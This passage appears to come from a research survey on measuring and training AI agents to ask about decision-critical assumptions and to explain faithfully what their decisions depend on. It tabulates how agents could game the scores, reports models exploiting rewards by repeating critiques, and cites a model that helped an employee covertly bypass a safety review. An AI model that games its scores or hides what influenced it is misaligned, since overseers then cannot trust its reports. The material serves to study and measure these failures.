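| Van 1 holds 80 crates. | 0.1 | Yes | Van 2 holds 80 crates. |

The scores are:

precision = 2 / 10 = 0.2

recall = 2 / 3 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 0.67 / (0.2 + 0.67) = 0.31

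regret-weighted recall = (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.7

F1 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. Regret-weighted recall is the share of the total regret that the agent's list covers. If the agent had found the bridge and missed the driver, its recall would still be 0.67, but its regret-weighted recall would be only 0.4. Ordinary recall gives equal weight to every fact that changes the best plan, although in Ask2Decide the regrets for these facts range from 0.003 to 0.836.

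Now suppose the agent's other eight entries include the twins about driver 2 and van 2. None of the four scores changes, because they already treat these entries as irrelevant. But the agent has listed two of the three assumptions that matter and two of the three twins, so there is no sign that it can tell which ones matter. It may list something about every driver and van and never consider bridges.

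A list with no twins would be better evidence, but still weak, because an agent that picked two of these six assumptions at random would have a one in five chance of picking two that matter. A tester therefore needs many such lists to draw a conclusion about the agent.

Regret-weighted recall is also flawed because regrets don't simply add up; the regret for missing a fact depends on what else the agent knows. If the tester counts only vehicle 1's return time and the ride limit in the dial-a-ride task, an agent that found only the return time would score 100% using the regrets for an agent that knows only the records, but 5% using the regrets for an agent that knows everything else. A tester with a solver can avoid choosing between these sets of regrets by giving the solver only the facts the agent found, then scoring the solver's plan against the true facts. This also separates the agent's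 ability to find facts from its ability to plan.

### How an agent could game the scores

An agent can improve each score without getting better at finding what matters:

| Measure | How to game it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | List one obvious assumption and stop. | Report recall as well. |
| Recall, with or without weights | List everything, or write one vague entry that covers everything. | Limit the length and require specific entries. |
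| F1 | Repeat correct entries in different words. | Count each fact once. |
| Difference between recall and the share of twins listed | List almost nothing, or learn how the designers write twins. | Report recall, and write new twins in a different style. |
| Loss of the last plan | Submit a guess and learn from the rejection. | Score the first plan. |

An agent can raise its score by repeating correct assumptions. If the delivery agent restated each of its two correct assumptions four more times, 10 of its 18 entries would be correct. Its precision would rise from 0.2 to 0.56 and its F1 from 0.31 to 0.61, although it had found nothing new. Repeated questions can raise Ask-F1 in the same way, because Trinh and colleagues count every relevant question towards its precision.

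Models do learn to exploit scoring rules. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write human-like critiques. When researchers rewarded recall, it wrote far too many critiques. When they used F1 in the reward and trained for longer, it learned to repeat identical ones. They then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly reduces the reward for clarifying questions when several seek the same information.

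Vague entries need a separate rule. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for catch-all questions, partial matches or facts that the user volunteers. The same rule would stop an agent from getting full marks by listing only the assumption that the records are up to date.

### When no solver can supply the answers

Most of an agent's work can't be written as a problem for a solver, so a tester needs another way to label which facts matter, such as human judgment. Ge and colleagues removed 178 facts from 100 requests for help with planning problems, assigned each fact one of three severity levels, and had human auditors check the levels. Facts at the highest level, such as whether a delivery route has to end where it started, change the problem itself. The lowest level includes facts such as whether vehicles may work past midnight.

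A tester could give each level a weight, but someone would have to decide how many lesser omissions are as bad as one severe one. The levels also describe how a fact affects the mathematical problem, which can change while the best plan stays the same. An agent could therefore get credit for finding a fact that Ask2Decide would call a twin because it doesn't change the best plan.

Ge and colleagues also record silent assumptions, where an agent treats something as settled without confirming it. For example, the agent may write that every van returns to the depot when nobody has said so. This is a useful addition to any score for a list of assumptions, because it catches those the agent relied on but left out.

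A tester can also label facts by experiment. Pu and colleagues removed each fact and checked whether agents then failed. *CLEAT* describes a more direct comparison, in which researchers start from the same point in a conversation and run the agent several times after it asks a particular question and several times without the question. The question's value is the difference between the average results.

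This value depends on the agent as well as the question. It is zero if the agent ignores the answer and can be negative if the agent misunderstands it. The labels therefore go out of date as the agent improves. They are also noisy. If about half of the runs succeed, comparing 20 runs with the question to 20 without it gives a difference in success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the smaller effects.

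*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute because it doesn't run the whole task again. Researchers delete a question and its answer from the conversation and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the correct final answer. The method works only if they already know the correct final answer, and it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do.

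For the database move, a tester could ask several experienced engineers, separately, what they would do if each assumption were true and if it were false, and how serious the consequences of the wrong choice would be. An experiment on the agent can't provide this information. If the engineers disagree about an assumption, the tester should find out why before using it to score anyone's list.

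## Training agents to ask about what matters

Researchers who can score an agent's questions can also train it to ask better ones. They can have it imitate examples, train it to prefer replies that lead to better conversations, or use reinforcement learning with a reward for the question, the outcome of the task, or both. Rewarding questions gives the agent feedback on each one, but that feedback is only as good as the rule used to score them. Rewarding the outcome is closer to what the user wants, but if an agent asks six questions and then completes the task, the outcome doesn't show which questions helped or whether it needed any of them.

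### Learning from examples

In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce example conversations that contain good questions, with mixed results. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples about financial tables gave better answers but never asked a question, even when the request was ambiguous.

*CLEAT* reports that imitation raised a small model's score on travel planning from 26.7 to 50.5, more than reinforcement learning on outcomes did. But in a guessing game that wasn't part of the training, the model trained by imitation scored 39.0, while the untrained model scored 49.1. The trained model may have learned which questions suited the example tasks without learning how to choose questions for a new task.

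Earlier researchers looked for ways to select good questions automatically. In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé ranked possible questions by an estimate of the expected value of perfect information, but their method didn't decide when to ask. STaR-GATE, from 2024, trained a model on its own conversations, keeping only those whose questions made a good personalised response more likely. Because it selects whole conversations, it doesn't show which question helped.

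In 2025, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi applied a similar idea to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one labelled better than the other. Someone who sees only the next reply may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer addresses the wrong problem. The researchers therefore labelled each pair by simulating how the conversation would continue after each reply. These labels show which reply was better, but not by how much.

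### Rewarding each gap the agent finds

Each task in Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench leaves out several needed facts. To train Qwen3 32B to ask for them, they gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and subtracted 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or asked about a fact it already had. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had asked about. They chose this reward because Ask-F1, the benchmark's main score, gives feedback only once per task. The penalty for repetition also prevents the model from gaining by repeating a good question, which it could do under Ask-F1.

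Suppose a task has four gaps. The model earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, for finding one, loses 0.1 for a useless question, and earns nothing for completing the task. On average, it gains from any question with more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap, and its total reward would still be positive if it asked five useless questions for every useful one.

The researchers trained separate models on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, a post announcing the results, report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. A chart in *HiL Bench*, a copy of the paper, gives the scores behind these gains:

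| New tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the same kind of task | After training on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% | 30% |
| Database | Passed in three attempts | 11% | 24% | – |
| Coding | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% | 12% |
| Coding | Passed in three attempts | 1% | 7% | – |

The measure for the chart's last column isn't labeled, but the numbers beside that column match the Ask-F1 scores. If the last column also shows Ask-F1 scores, training on one kind of task produced about half of the improvement on the other.

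The gain in completed tasks is less certain because there were only 30 test tasks. The number of database tasks the model passed rose from about three to seven, and the number of coding tasks from almost none to two. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. Its precision and recall both improved, so it didn't just ask more often. However, every task in training and testing had gaps, and the model asked about them through the same tool, so it may partly have learned to expect gaps. A test on complete requests could have shown whether it had.

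### Weighting questions by how much the answers help

HiL-Bench's reward gives every gap in the information equal weight. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead estimated which kinds of missing information matter most to a coding agent, and used the estimates to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions for the agent.

They first sorted the information missing from 112 vague software issues into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues, leaving out randomly chosen categories, and a coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten versions without asking anything. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the original text. The researchers fitted a model that predicted success from the categories present, and used Shapley values to divide the effect among them. They scaled the results into weights that add up to 1:

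| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is going wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the solution | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
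| Outside references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The weights are rough estimates with overlapping confidence intervals, so the researchers treat the order as indicative only. They also average the size of each effect regardless of its direction, so cases where including a category lowered the predicted chance of success still add to its weight. The order conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found that a statement of the desired behaviour helped coding agents but reproduction steps and environment details didn't. Different agents and tasks may depend on different information, so anyone using this method should probably re-estimate the weights for their own agent.

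CLARITI's training began with imitation of 3,000 examples. After that, the model often asked about details already in the request, or fell back on stock questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues. They considered the success of the coding agent too expensive to use as a reward, because it would have to work for up to 30 steps to test each set of questions. Instead, a language model scored each set in four stages:

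1. **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer. It discourages the model from reading that a build fails with exit code 1 and then asking for the exit code.
2. **Diversity** is the share of questions that aren't similar to others in the set or to questions about other issues. It discourages reusable templates, such as a general request for version numbers.
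3. **Answerability** is the share of questions whose answers appear in the original issue. It discourages questions about things users can't see, such as the order in which internal components run.
4. **Task relevance** is the average weight of the categories the questions belong to. It discourages the model from concentrating on whatever is most often missing, whether or not it affects success.

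A set that scores too low at one stage gets no reward and doesn't reach the next. The order matters because redundant questions are easy to answer and would score well on answerability if the first stage hadn't removed them. The final reward is the average of the four scores.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 vague issues, with a simulated user who answered from the original text. The table also includes two versions that they trained without one of the stages.

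| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Questions the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| Imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| CLARITI without task relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Original issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

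Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI recovered 88% of the agent's performance with the original issue, but that figure includes issues the agent could solve without asking anything. CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between the agent's performance without questions and its performance with the original issue, while GPT-5 closed 69%. That is a difference of only three issues out of 250, so CLARITI's main improvement over GPT-5 is that it asked 41% fewer questions. More than 60% of the questions it did ask were still redundant or unanswerable.

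Removing the answerability stage eliminated almost all of the benefit. The researchers infer that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 asked about three questions per issue that the user couldn't usefully answer, roughly twice as many as CLARITI without this stage, and its agent solved far more issues. Removing the stage probably also made the remaining questions worse in some way that the scores don't capture. The researchers didn't test removing either of the first two stages, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

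The remedies could also discourage good questions. "Does anything apart from the website use the old server?" is a sensible question before any database move, but if the training set contained many such moves, the diversity score would penalise the question as a template. The answerability score would penalise it whenever the user didn't know the answer, even though "I don't know" gives the agent a reason to keep the old copy until someone finds out.

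CLARITI also has to ask all its questions before the coding agent starts work, so it can't ask about gaps that appear only later. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it struggled with gaps that can't be noticed without a deep understanding of the code.

### Rewarding replies that change the next step

A more direct approach is to reward a question if the reply changes what the agent does. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this reward with one for the outcome. Like CLARITI and CLEAT, it builds on GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training makes its better attempts more likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them. Early in training, this happened in 31 to 81% of groups, depending on the model and the test. In those groups, an agent that asked the right question and then made a mistake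 got no more credit than one that asked nothing.

To give credit for the question, the researchers take the agent's actual next action and calculate how likely the agent was to take it, first with the user's reply and then with the words "No information found" in place of the reply:

reward = average over the words of the next action of [log P(word | reply) − log P(word | no reply)]

The calculation uses word fragments rather than whole words and doesn't require running the task again. This reward counts for more when attempts at the same task have similar outcomes than when their outcomes differ.

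The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B. The other training methods are three established ways of using reinforcement learning for tasks with several steps.

| Test | Untrained | Best of three other training methods | InfoPO without the outcome reward | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code with a user | 15.3% | 36.1% | 28.5% | 43.9% |
| Telecom support | 10.6% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
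| Retail support | 22.5% | 23.4% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Airline support | 6.2% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 10.0% |

In all three kinds of customer support, a model trained only to get replies that changed its next action did worse than the untrained model, so the outcome reward is essential.

One possible reason is that a reply can change an action without improving it. InfoPO's reward, averaged over the possible replies, measures how much information the reply carries about the next action, so it has the same weakness as choosing questions by uncertainty. If another program is very unlikely to read the old database, the agent could get a higher reward for asking which of two equally good names to give the new database than for asking whether anything still reads the old one, because the name determines part of its next command.

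A model might also exploit the reward by asking open questions that produce long, rambling replies. Kong and colleagues checked for this by categorizing the 10% of turns with the highest rewards. Questions about a specific relevant detail made up 58.8% of these turns, and general open questions made up 12.4%. Open questions became much more common when the researchers stopped adjusting the weight of the information reward based on outcomes, so the adjustment appears to discourage them effectively.

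*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents a reward that is higher when the reply to a question makes a fixed copy of the model more likely to produce the correct answer. The model also gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request without asking or asks about a clear one. After this training, the model that had never asked a question did so for 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. In this dataset, 16% of requests are ambiguous. If the test has the same share, about three in five of the requests the model asked about were clear.

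### Comparing runs with and without a question

CLEAT trains an agent with the comparison described earlier, in which the agent continues from the same point both with and without a particular question. The value of asking about *z* at point *h* in the conversation is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

where *Q* is the average outcome if the agent asks about *z* first, and *V* is the average outcome if it carries on as it normally would. It can still ask questions of its own in either case, so a question has no value if the agent would have asked it anyway or succeeded without it.

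In the database move, suppose there is a 5% chance that another program reads the old copy. An agent that deletes the copy without asking has an expected value of 50, and one that keeps it without asking has an expected value of 80. Asking and getting a correct answer raises the expected value to 99, so asking adds 49 for the first agent but only 19 for the second. The value of asking therefore changes as training changes what the agent would do without asking.

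Each round of training has these steps:

1. A fixed procedure lists up to six things the agent could ask about at a given point in a task.
2. A small network called the controller, which predicts the value of each question, helps choose two of them. The choice of the second doesn't depend on the predictions, so that questions the controller undervalues still get a chance.
3. The agent runs the rest of the task five times: twice without either question, twice after the first and once after the second. The simulated user wants the same thing each time.
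4. The results train the controller to predict values better, and train the agent to choose questions and use the answers.

Two runs on each side give a very noisy estimate, but the controller can learn because it fits its predictions to many comparisons. After training, it has the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

*CLEAT* compares this method with imitation, GRPO with an outcome reward, and InfoPO, all using Qwen3-4B. The scores are averages over three runs.

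| Test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | InfoPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 50.5 | 42.3 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether a request is incomplete | 65.7 | 77.5 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 84.0 |
| Questions with missing information | 38.7 | 43.9 | 39.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Questions with a false premise | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| Airline support | 23.8 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
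| Retail support | 20.9 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom support | 20.0 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 24.9 |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, including three not shown here. Its advantage is large in the first two rows but only one or two points in several others. Those smaller differences could be chance, since scores typically varied by two or three points between runs. In airline support, a method that requires no training and has the agent ask when it is uncertain enough about what the user wants scored 33.3.

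How the tests score outcomes may explain part of this pattern. In the travel test, an agent earns points for drawing out the user's preferences as well as for its final recommendation. In the tests of incomplete requests and false premises, the training reward includes points for resolving what was missing or wrong. In those tests, CLEAT's outcome reward is therefore partly a reward for finding gaps. The customer support test gives credit only for completing the task, and there CLEAT beat the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

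Ablations on six of the tests support the main idea more directly. Scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points if the controller stopped learning once the agent's training began, which fits the argument that the value of a question changes with the agent. When the controller favoured questions whose answers revealed most about the user's goal, rather than those that most improved the outcome, the airline score fell from 35.0 to 23.3. This was below the 26.7 the agent reached when it chose questions for training without such guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the work.

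The agent also kept most of its improvement without the controller. On travel planning, it scored 59.5 when it chose its own questions from the list. A version of GRPO that used the same list scored 44.8, so having the list doesn't explain the gain.

The tests with false premises are especially relevant to assumptions, because the agent has to question something the user stated. In one test, the user claimed that English adjectives go in order of word length. CLEAT's agent challenged the rule and answered correctly, while agents trained with two other methods asked about something else and then applied the false rule. CLEAT's agent resolved every false premise in 51% of these tasks, compared with 41% for the untrained model. In tasks with missing information, it resolved every gap only 35% of the time.

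CLEAT needs an environment where researchers can rerun a task from the same point with the same user. This is easy with a simulated user but rarely possible with a real one. The agent also can't learn the value of questions that never appear on the list of candidates, although it can still ask them.

### Finding a gap or changing the decision

These rewards differ in how closely they match the aim of finding decision-critical assumptions.

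| Method | What earns the reward | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench training (Trinh and colleagues) | Asking about a fact on the list of gaps | Finding a gap |
| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Asking answerable, varied questions in categories that tend to affect success | Finding a gap, weighted by category |
| *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* | Asking about an ambiguous request, getting a helpful reply, and answering correctly | Finding a gap and improving the answer |
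| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | Getting a reply that changes the next action, and completing the task | Changing the action, and the outcome |
| *CLEAT* | Doing better after asking than without asking | Improving the outcome |

Rewarding an agent for finding gaps works on HiL-Bench because every gap there blocks the task. In ordinary work most gaps are harmless, and an agent trained this way could get as much reward for asking which software version the old server runs as for asking about the billing program. CLARITI's weights only partly fix this because they apply to whole categories, so a question about software versions gets the same weight whether or not the version matters.

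For planning problems, a solver could provide a more exact reward. The reward for asking about a fact could equal the regret that Tang and colleagues calculate for that fact. Questions about twins would then get no reward, because twins leave the best plan unchanged.

Even a reward based on outcomes can fail to teach an agent to check an assumption that is nearly always true. CLEAT's agent trains on at most 1,920 points in conversations. If all of them were database moves with a 1% chance that another program reads the old copy, only about 19 would include such a program. In the rest, an agent that was going to delete the copy would get the same result whether or not it asked. The agent would learn to ask from the few disasters only if the reward reflected how bad they were, and a benchmark that scores each task as a success or a failure would count the loss of a company's billing data the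 same as any other failure. Trainers could include more cases in which a plausible assumption is false and make the penalty proportional to the damage. They would also need enough cases in which it is true, or the agent might learn to ask every time.

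## Training models to report what their decisions depend on

A model can learn to ask users good questions without learning what its own decisions depend on. Untrained models are unreliable at reporting this. A flip test finds the correct answer by changing a premise and checking whether the decision changes, so researchers can use it to train models. They reward the model for naming a premise if and only if the decision changes. Nobody has to know in advance what the model relies on or judge whether its explanation sounds convincing.

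### From a changed premise to a reward

Suppose the agent moving the database has a connection log that shows only the website. The trainer runs the task 30 times with this log and 30 times with a log that also shows the billing program. The agent deletes the old copy in 27 of the first 30 runs and 3 of the second 30, so its decision depends on whether another program reads the copy. The trainer then restores the original log and changes the old server's software from version 15 to 16. The agent deletes the copy in 26 of 30 runs, so the version makes no real difference.

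In a new context, the trainer shows the agent the original task and its decision to delete, and has it write several explanations of what that decision depended on. An explanation earns a point for naming a premise that mattered, and a point for leaving out one that didn't.

| Explanation | Other programs | Software version | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the deletion. | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
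| Only the website reads the copy, and the server runs version 15. | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the website reads the copy. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning then makes explanations like the third more likely.

Suppose another agent deletes the copy in 27 of 30 runs whichever log it sees. For this agent, the first explanation earns the full reward, because its decision doesn't depend on other programs. The decision is reckless, but the reward measures only whether the explanation matches the agent's behaviour.

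Like the flip test, the reward misses premises that matter only in combination. If the agent would keep the copy only when both another program reads it and the backup is incomplete, changing either premise alone doesn't change its decision. The trainer would then teach the agent to leave out both premises.

### Reporting preferences that researchers instilled

To check a model's self-reports precisely, researchers can give it preferences that they already know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using versions from August and July 2024. They invented 100 settings in which a character repeatedly chooses between two options. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor chooses between refrigerators. The options in each setting differ in five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers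 gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale.

They trained both models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models couldn't look at their earlier choices to infer the answer.

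Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested whether the training improved reports about preferences the models already had, using 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used.

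| Preferences | Training in self-report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Already present | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Already present | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, and at 0.75 they account for just over half. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, the reported weights had almost no correlation with the instilled ones, so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy on the instilled preferences.

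The improvement carried over fully to preferences the models already had, but Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between two options with five attributes. They don't claim that the models were introspecting, since training a preference into a model may also train it to describe that preference. A list of weights also can't describe a decision in which two facts matter only together, as the reader and the backup do.

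Model size may matter too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the first experiment with the Qwen3 family of models. Only a model with 32 billion parameters accurately reported the random preferences, although nobody had trained it to report them.

### Rewarding a mention exactly when it is true

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the flip test into a reward for ordinary written explanations. They inserted something into a question, either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, its explanation should mention that word. The reward is

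*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise

where *I* is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in these steps:

1. The model answers the question with and without the insertion, in separate contexts, which gives *I*.
2. In a new context, the model sees the altered question and its own answer, and writes 16 explanations.
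3. A program checks each explanation for the inserted words and assigns the reward.
4. Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

The insertion changed the answer in half the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would score only 0.5 on average.

Before training, there was almost no correlation between which insertions mattered and which ones the models mentioned. Training on random words raised it to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, and training on hints raised it to 0.66 and 0.61. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means a model correctly mentions or omits the insertion 83% of the time, and 0.40 means 70%. The improvement extended to datasets not used in training, with correlations of up to 0.69, but much less to the other kind of insertion. Llama reached 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but training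 on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

The researchers also trained versions of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models improved at that question but still left the insertion out when they wrote explanations. So a model can learn to recognise an influence when someone points to it, and still not bring it up. (Cheah and colleagues report exactly the same correlations on hints for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.)

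Models trained with the reward also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but may leave out context a reader needs. The models did not get the reward by copying more of the question.

Another problem is that the researchers determined which insertions mattered before training began, and those labels can go out of date as training changes the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this may do less harm than it seems. They used flip tests of the original model to train Qwen3-8B to predict how removing part of a prompt would change its response, and penalised it for changing its behaviour in other respects. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat. When the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 63 to 82% of the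 time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the labels. The model learned to explain itself if at least about 70% of the labels matched its current behaviour, but below that level its explanations became much less accurate. Each model learned only one narrow task, such as predicting the effect of a hint. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that a round of training teaches a model about its earlier behaviour, and that the benefit is limited to the types of question used in training.

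### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If an agent says it would keep a database that the billing program needs, but then deletes one, a trainer can remove the inconsistency by teaching the agent either to say it would delete the database or to keep it. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches. The method samples an explanation and a behaviour from the model in separate contexts, scores how well they agree, and uses reinforcement learning to update the explanation, the behaviour or both.

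The first test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the chance of heads for only half of them. For 40 of the other 50, they then rewarded the model for stating chances that matched its own flips. On the ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the model's stated chances and how often its own flips landed heads rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin.

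The second test used requests that a model might refuse. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a general rule for how it handled each category of request, such as requests for hate speech, and a language model, in separate calls, judged whether Llama's responses followed the rule. A separate model then used the rules to predict Llama's behaviour. The first row of the table uses the measure of gain described earlier, where a negative figure means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

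| | Untrained | Explanations trained | Behaviour trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the observer's predictions | −9% | 81% | −29% | 66% |
| Refused when the rule implied it should | 36% | 92% | 62% | 91% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15% | – | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1–3% | 3% | 10% | 7% |

Training the explanations made the model much more predictable, and training the behaviour made it much safer. The right choice for a developer depends on whether the explanation or the behaviour was better to begin with. Training an agent to follow its stated rule would be right if the rule is to keep any database that another program needs, but it would make the agent more dangerous if the rule is to delete whatever the user names.

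A model can also reach agreement by becoming vague. Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is also consistent. The researchers discouraged these shortcuts by requiring rules to name what the model would and wouldn't do, and by penalising needless refusals. They also needed examples on both sides of each rule. Qwen3-8B refused too rarely for them to test its rules. In the database task, a training set where nothing reads the old copy would have the same problem, because an agent that checks for other programs would behave identically to one that ignores them.

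### Training on real conversations

Inserted words and hints are convenient because the trainer already knows what might have influenced the model. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues instead studied influences that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.6 or another model found these by editing prompts, most of them from real users. In one case, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

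The investigations provided two kinds of training data. In the first, the model saw its own conversation and a proposed edit, and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change its behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions, from investigations that cost about $26,000. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 questions from investigations it ran on itself, so it was not learning from a stronger model.

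They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, the hint was a user's opinion about whether somebody had behaved badly, and in the other it was a cue given with an exam question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model reported that removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model and hint | Hint mattered: before | Hint mattered: after | Hint didn't matter: before | Hint didn't matter: after |
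|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% | 83% | 99% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

The smaller model learned to distinguish the cases well for opinions and moderately well for exam cues. The larger one rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the hints that had changed its answer.

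On new investigations, both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 from reading the same conversation. They probably hadn't learned to introspect, because a different model trained on the same data did equally well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found that models could be trained to explain themselves better than other models could explain them. They used the same pair of models, and one of their tasks was to predict the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned its general tendencies, which takes more data when the behaviour is more varied.

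In the second kind of training, the model learned to write a full report on the causes of its behavior, with the edits that would demonstrate each one. This worked less well than the first kind. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at saying whether a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus 4.8, but the smaller model didn't improve.

The researchers also gave the reports to the same five observers that the untrained models' explanations had failed to help. The trained reports helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The reports named specific edits with great confidence and were often wrong. The training examples may have encouraged this, because they contained the results of real experiments. The model had learned to write as if it had such results, even though it had none at test time.

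### Why some studies found larger improvements

Karvonen and colleagues offer several reasons why their results on written explanations are worse than others'. One is that most earlier training used planted hints, where there is one possible influence and one behaviour to explain. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, support this reason well because they used the same method on two kinds of change. They rewarded a model for reasoning that helped an observer predict its answer to an altered question. When the alteration removed a planted cue, a score that combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points. When the alteration was more general, such as asking the same question about a different substance, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on one kind of change did not help with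 the other.

Hase and Potts also found that training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer. The cues against an answer changed the model's answers almost as often. An entry in the connection log that shows the billing program is evidence against deleting the copy, so an agent trained mostly on cues that favour an answer may not learn to report that entry's effect.

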